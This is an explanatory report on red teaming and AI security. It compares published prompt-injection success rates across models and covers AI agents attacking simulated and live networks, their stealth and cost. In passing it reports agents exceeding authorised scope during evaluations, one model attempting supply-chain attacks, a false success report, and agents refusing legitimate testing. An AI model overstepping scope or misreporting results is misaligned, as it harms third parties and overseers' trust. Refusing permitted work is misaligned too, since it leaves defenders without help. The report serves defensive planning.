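| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% | 9.70% | 31 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | 2.68% | 27 of 40 |

Fable 5.1 is the strongest of the three models against the fixed attacks, but it is clearly weaker than Opus 5 against Shade. A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5, did better against Shade than any of them, with Shade succeeding in 0.3 percent of attempts and in seven scenarios. The two tests differ partly because the fixed set also covers other kinds of agent. But on the fixed set's coding scenarios alone, the attacks beat Fable 5.1 only 0.3 percent of the time within 15 attempts, while a single attempt by Shade succeeded 9.26 percent of the time, so the larger number of attempts can't explain the gap. The fixed benchmark would mislead a company choosing a model to write its software.

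Anthropic also tested Fable 5.1 with probes, extra software that looks for injected instructions. The probes cut Shade's successful attempts by 78 percent, to 2.05 percent of all attempts, but the number of broken scenarios fell by only 42 percent, to 18. The second reduction matters more against an attacker who can keep trying. Shade had not practised against Fable 5.1, so an attacker who had done so might do better.

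### Why success rates from different tests cannot be compared

Published attack success rates for a single model can range from zero to well over half. The next table adds two sources. VentureBeat summarises Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026, and *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) describes an independent testing platform whose tasks include attacks on legal work.

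| Model | Test | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan competition, all attempts | 0.5% |
| Opus 4.5 | Attacks that had already beaten some model there | 2.5% |
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan's strong attacks, one attempt | 4.7% |
| Opus 4.5 | The same, within 100 attempts | 63% |
| Opus 4.6 | Coding, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | DTap, in Anthropic's own agent software | 9.5% |
| Opus 4.6 | DTap, in OpenClaw, an open-source agent program | 12.5% |
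| Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer by its screen, one attempt | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | The same, within 200 attempts | 78.6% |

None of these figures is wrong. They answer different questions, and a headline usually leaves the question out.

The choice of denominator can change a success rate fourfold. Competitors in the Gray Swan event could try an attack, look at the result and submit it for judging only if it seemed to have worked. The organisers divided the successes by all attempts, which gives an overall rate of 3.2 percent. Dividing by the 67,634 submissions would have given 12.8 percent.

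Benchmarks also change while keeping their names. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that when Anthropic released Opus 5, Gray Swan's attacks succeeded against it 2.0 percent of the time within 15 attempts. Anthropic's September report gives 4.8 percent for the same model on the same benchmark, but the benchmark had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks by then, so Opus 5 had probably not become worse. The article's headline is based on a different test, in which no attack succeeded against browser agents in 129 scenarios. That result applied to Anthropic's own software, and other companies build agents on the same model without all of that software's protections.

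Test results reported for one model sometimes come partly from another. Anthropic's safeguards pass some risky requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, which answered in roughly half of Fable 5.1's coding runs on the benchmark. This was a reasonable way to test the product, since customers get the same arrangement, and the success rate was about the same whichever model answered. But the figure is a poor measure of Fable 5.1 alone.

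A developer's own tests can overstate its improvements. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in an internal test, the share of indirect attacks the model resisted rose from 96.23 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79 percent for GPT-6 Astra, so successful attacks became 18 times rarer. On Gray Swan's benchmark of 1,810 attacks, the success rate within 15 attempts fell only about threefold, from 27.0 to 8.5 percent. OpenAI trains its models against the same automated attacker it uses in the internal test, and a model may learn to resist that attacker better than it resists others. Allowing for the number of attempts doesn't reconcile the two results. At OpenAI's internal rates, 15 independent attempts would succeed at least once 44 percent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 27.0 percent on the benchmark, and 3 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra, compared with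 8.5 percent.

GPT-6 Astra's 8.5 percent and Fable 5.1's 1.0 percent are about as comparable as published figures get, because the same tester ran nearly the same attacks with the same number of attempts. Both models had safeguards switched on, though not the same ones. The gap is large enough that Fable 5.1 is probably more robust against known attacks, but the figures don't show that it is more robust against an attacker like Shade.

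A low attack success rate can even be a sign of weakness in the model. In the DTap tests, attacks on an open model called OSS-120B succeeded 30.9 percent of the time, compared with 66.2 percent for the more capable GPT-5.2. DTap explains that OSS-120B could handle less text and so missed some of the injected instructions. The ordinary requests in the bank's test plan would help expose this kind of weakness.

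An average can also obscure the harm that matters most. CAISI's five tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to running a malicious program, which was among the more successful attacks. The bank's directors would want a separate rate for the theft of customer data, even if it were based on fewer attempts.

If the bank is choosing between two models, it should test both in its support agent with the same permissions and safeguards, and have the same team attack them equally often and score the results by the same rules. Identical attacks may still favour one model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that Shade learned its methods against Claude models, so its results for models from different companies should be interpreted with caution. The red team should therefore have time to develop new attacks against each model.

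## AI agents as the attackers

Shade, the automated attacker in Anthropic's tests, looks for weaknesses in other AI agents. Agents can now break into ordinary company networks too. A company may use an agent to test its own defences, and a government institute or an AI developer may let a model attack a simulated company to find out how dangerous the model would be if someone misused it.

Testing an organization's defenses and measuring how dangerous a model is call for different tests. A bank testing its own defenses wants an agent about as capable as its likely attackers, and it can't let the agent break anything. An institute measuring a model's danger wants to see the most the model can do, so it switches off the safeguards that would make the model refuse and runs the test on a network that nobody depends on.

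### How a cyber range works

A cyber range is a simulated company network for practice attacks. It has computers, accounts and passwords like a real company's, but no customers an attack could harm.

A simpler test is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model exploits a weakness to retrieve a hidden flag. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, succeeded at expert-level challenges 73 percent of the time, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which is separate from the American CAISI. No model could complete a challenge at that level before April 2025. But each challenge tests one skill, while a real attack may need dozens of steps across many machines.

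AISI's range The Last Ones lets evaluators score such an attack. The goal is to take over the whole network. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps, starting with reconnaissance, so it can also compare models that never reach the goal. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average, and Mythos Preview completed 22. AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours to complete all 32.

Each run also has a limit, here 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview's results were still improving at that limit, so some of its failed runs might have succeeded with more tokens. A range result is hard to interpret without the token limit, just as an attack success rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts.

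### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to take over The Last Ones, a small and weakly defended network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's ranges, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) summarises the results AISI published in May for a newer version of Mythos Preview. The results for Zero Energy, the hardest range so far, came in December.

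| Range | Model | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version, May | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version, May | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol, December | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra, December | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra, December | 12 of 12 |

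The rise from 3 to 6 successes on The Last Ones is weak evidence of progress. If both versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time. The result on Cooling Tower is more interesting because no model had completed that range, which includes industrial equipment, before. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure was no evidence of whether it could attack industrial machines.

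Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that experts spent five months building it and expected it to resist attack for some time. They designed it with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Its defences are stronger than those of The Last Ones and, unlike that network, it has no planted route to the goal, so a model has to find weaknesses that the builders left by accident.

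AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) puts the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run at $168. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). GPT-6 Astra would also have had a twelfth run, but an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped it, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

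Twelve successes in a row are still compatible with a true success rate as low as 78 percent. The difference between 78 and 100 percent hardly matters to an attacker who can pay for a second run, but it matters more to AISI, which can't use a range that a model beats every time to test whether the next model is better.

### The conditions of the December test

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody defended the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

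Switching off the safeguards is right for measuring danger, since an attacker may find a way round them, but the result doesn't describe the public product. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to get round the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A determined attacker can reword a refused request, but would have to keep doing so through a long attack while OpenAI monitors the account.

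The setup error gave the newer models extra access, and AISI was right to disclose it. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same access, as seems likely, the error can't explain why only the newer models succeeded. But it makes the test a poor guide to how often they would get in from outside.

Results like these can affect a model's release. A model can reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold by developing, without human help, working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many hardened real systems. In August OpenAI delayed Astra after safety tests put it at that level, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI later released the model. Feffer and colleagues had previously found no red teaming exercise that led a developer to hold back a model.

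### What a range leaves out

These ranges measure whether a model reaches the goal. In April, AISI warned that its ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so a model could reach the goal without avoiding detection.

If a model could carry out all 32 steps of The Last Ones every time, but each step had an independent 5 percent chance of raising an alert that somebody acts on, the model would finish unnoticed in only 19 percent of runs. With a 1 percent chance per step, it would finish unnoticed in 72 percent of runs, but its score on the range would be perfect in both cases.

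Speed helps an attacker, but perhaps less than headlines suggest. The water organisation in CISA's test isolated the first infected computers within 20 minutes, while the fastest Zero Energy run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. The federal agency in the SILENTSHIELD test didn't recognise the intrusion in five months and would probably have lost its network even to the slowest run.

The closest thing to a published stealth test is in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models' hacking skills. On the evasion tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52 percent of the time and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, 51 percent. On scenarios that require a complete attack, the average success rate was 59 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra therefore seems much better than its predecessor at finishing attacks but hardly better at hiding them. However, the evasion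 tasks are short and separate, so they can't show whether either model would stay hidden through a whole attack.

Irregular's results also make Zero Energy look less conclusive. Neither model solved any of the "Elite" challenges on real software and hardware, the highest of four levels of difficulty. (The levels are a rough guide at best, since both models did better on "Hard" challenges than on "Medium" ones.)

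AISI said in April that it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response. Nobody seems to have published a test of a leading model against live defenders yet. The Cathedral dispute came close to being such a test by accident, but there is no complete public record of what Anthropic's monitoring missed.

A useful test would put a blue team in the range and measure how often the model reached the goal, how often it did so before anyone contained it, and how a human red team did under the same conditions. The blue team would also need to see ordinary traffic and false alarms, or it would treat everything unusual as the attack.

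A simulated company also has no employees to deceive. Experiments with AI-made phishing suggest that this makes the ranges harder to attack than real companies, because a model can't trick someone into giving it a password.

### Agents and professionals on a live network

The best comparison with human testers took place on a real network. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested ten professionals and several AI agents on a university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. The researchers, most of them at Stanford, built one of the agents, ARTEMIS. A supervising model divides up the work, helper agents can pursue several leads at once, and a checking stage is meant to weed out false findings.

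Everybody received an account with a student's permissions. Each professional received $2,000 and could do up to ten hours of active work. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but the researchers counted only the first ten. They scored each valid finding by how serious it was and how much skill it took.

| Tester | Valid findings | Share of reports that were valid | Score | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
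| Best professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 | About $60 |
| ARTEMIS with a mixture of models | 9 | 82% | 95.2 | $59 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 6 | 55% | 53.2 | $18 |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with GPT-5 | 4 | 57% | 38.6 | Not given |

ARTEMIS with a mixture of models came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals, and cost about as much as hiring a person. The paper's abstract follows this result with a cost of $18 an hour, but that figure is for a different version, which beat only five of the professionals.

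The human rate of $60 an hour is based on an average salary, and a client would pay a security firm more. But the agents' costs leave out the people who watched them. A member of the research team followed every run and could stop it, while someone in the university's IT department monitored the network. Including one observer at $60 an hour would bring the cost of the cheaper version to $78 an hour.

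Modern browsers refused to open the login page of one old server, and the professionals gave up on it, but ARTEMIS broke in. It missed a serious flaw that eight of the ten professionals found, because exploiting it required clicking through a graphical interface. It also reported a successful login when the server had only sent it back to the login page. When the researchers later gave it hints about four flaws it had missed, it found each of them at least once. Its main difficulty seems to have been recognising promising weaknesses, since it could usually exploit them when told where to look.

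The software around a model made a large difference. GPT-5 beat five professionals as part of ARTEMIS but only two as part of Codex. Two other agents refused the task, but the same models did not refuse when ARTEMIS used them. A safeguard can therefore block an honest tester who uses standard software without stopping someone who builds their own.

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the study was too small for statistical tests. It was also a penetration test, not a red team test. The IT staff knew about it and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked, so the results can't show whether an agent would go unnoticed. Because the models date from 2025 or earlier, the results probably understate what an agent could do in December 2026.

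### What the review of automated red teaming supports

In *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) recommend relying mainly on automated tests and reserving human experts for the most complex or novel attacks. They present this in the introduction as an answer to cyberattacks on organisations in general, but most of the research they discuss is about tricking AI applications into giving harmful answers. It is therefore poor evidence for replacing the human red teamers who attack a bank's network.

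Within that narrower field, the review makes a good case for testing with attackers that adapt. It cites research in which such attackers got past recent defences more than 90 percent of the time, although the same defences had stopped nearly all attacks in fixed tests. It also warns about using one AI model to judge whether an attack on another has succeeded. In one study, the share of harmful answers that a judge missed rose by up to 24 percentage points when the style of the answers changed.

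The bank's red team has less need of such a judge, because a marked record has either left the bank or it hasn't. An agent's list of weaknesses can include mistakes, as the false login report shows, so somebody has to reproduce each finding before an engineer spends a day on it.

### What real attackers do with agents

Official warnings became much more concrete in the autumn of 2026. In late September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were releasing patches at record rates but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, the head of the NCSC warned that an "unprecedented rise" in incidents was a real prospect. Three weeks later, the agency said that since September it had seen "a marked rise" in attacks that used AI.

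*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers were using software originally designed for red teaming, combined with cheap open models or with access to commercial models from illegal resellers. One such program, Artex, was reportedly used to attack the European Commission. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that the speed, scale, persistence and cost of attacks had changed, but that the weaknesses were not new and the tools gave a typical attacker no new abilities.

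AISI published the Zero Energy results on 1 December. The same day, Peter Haigh wrote in NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". NCSC wants organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install security updates within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

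These warnings concern two different attackers. The NCSC's November evidence describes people who exploit familiar weaknesses with cheap models. The Zero Energy result shows that the best models, without safeguards, can find weaknesses nobody planted. A foreign state might well have abilities similar to those of GPT-6.2 Astra, though it would be a mistake to assume that every criminal gang does. A bank could use such a state attacker for the "scenario X" in its next TIBER-EU test.

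The insurer's ordinary gang needs a new profile as well. Its aims are probably the same, since NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) considers AI unlikely to change what attackers want. But the gang can now work through the night, try every exposed machine soon after a flaw becomes public, and come back the next day. It also has less need to choose its victims. At $168 each, attacks on a thousand companies would cost $168,000, so a firm that was never worth a specialist's week may be worth a machine's afternoon. (That price comes from an undefended simulation, so it is only a rough guide.)

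A red team imitating this gang should therefore be quick, persistent and fairly noisy. It should also measure how long the insurer takes to install an urgent update, because an agent can exploit a known flaw while the engineers are still scheduling the update.

### Letting an agent test all the time

If the insurer ran an agent against its own network for eight hours every night, at $18 an hour, it would spend about $53,000 a year, not counting the cost of supervision. The network changes every week, but the human red team comes only once a year. An agent could discover within a day that an engineer had put another maintenance password on the shared drive.

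The insurer may first have trouble finding a model that will do the work. Many defenders have met frequent refusals, and Axios reports that OpenAI responded by offering vetted defenders a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol. Criminals can use an open model without being vetted.

AI agents can also exceed the authorised scope of a test. Over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that independent tests still found scope violations. Both can be true, because an improved model may still overstep sometimes.

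Continuous testing makes even a rare fault likely to occur. If an agent leaves its scope once in 10,000 actions and takes 5,000 actions a night, it has a 39 percent chance of doing so on any given night and a 97 percent chance over a week. The insurer therefore needs a barrier that blocks connections to other companies, whatever the agent does. In the ARTEMIS study, researchers could also stop a run in three independent ways: by ending the program, shutting down its computer or cutting off its network. None of the agents left the permitted scope, but two short runs under constant supervision provide little evidence of how agents would behave over a year of unattended runs.

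An agent can do damage without leaving its scope. A large scan can slow down an important service, and some database tests can change or delete data. The insurer should let the agent try risky steps on a copy first, and keep it away from the system that pays claims.

An agent can also make work for other people. Nearly half of the reports from the $18 version of ARTEMIS were wrong, and somebody would have to check them all. Correct reports can be a burden too. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), the head of the NCSC describes suppliers that fix hundreds of flaws in a single update. If the insurer's engineers can repair two weaknesses a day, an agent that finds twenty more every night mostly adds to the backlog. It would help more by working out which weaknesses lead to the claims database.

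If an agent attacks the network every night, the blue team may suffer most, because analysts may assume that a real intruder is the agent. An analyst once dismissed a login at three in the morning because it looked like the nightly backup. The insurer could mark the agent's accounts so that analysts can recognise them, but then the attacks would no longer test detection.

It makes more sense to separate finding weaknesses from testing the analysts. The agent can work openly, looking for old passwords, checking that earlier repairs still hold and sending its findings to a person who reproduces them. A few times a year, the control team can have a red team or a closely supervised agent use unmarked accounts without warning the analysts, and time how long they take to notice.
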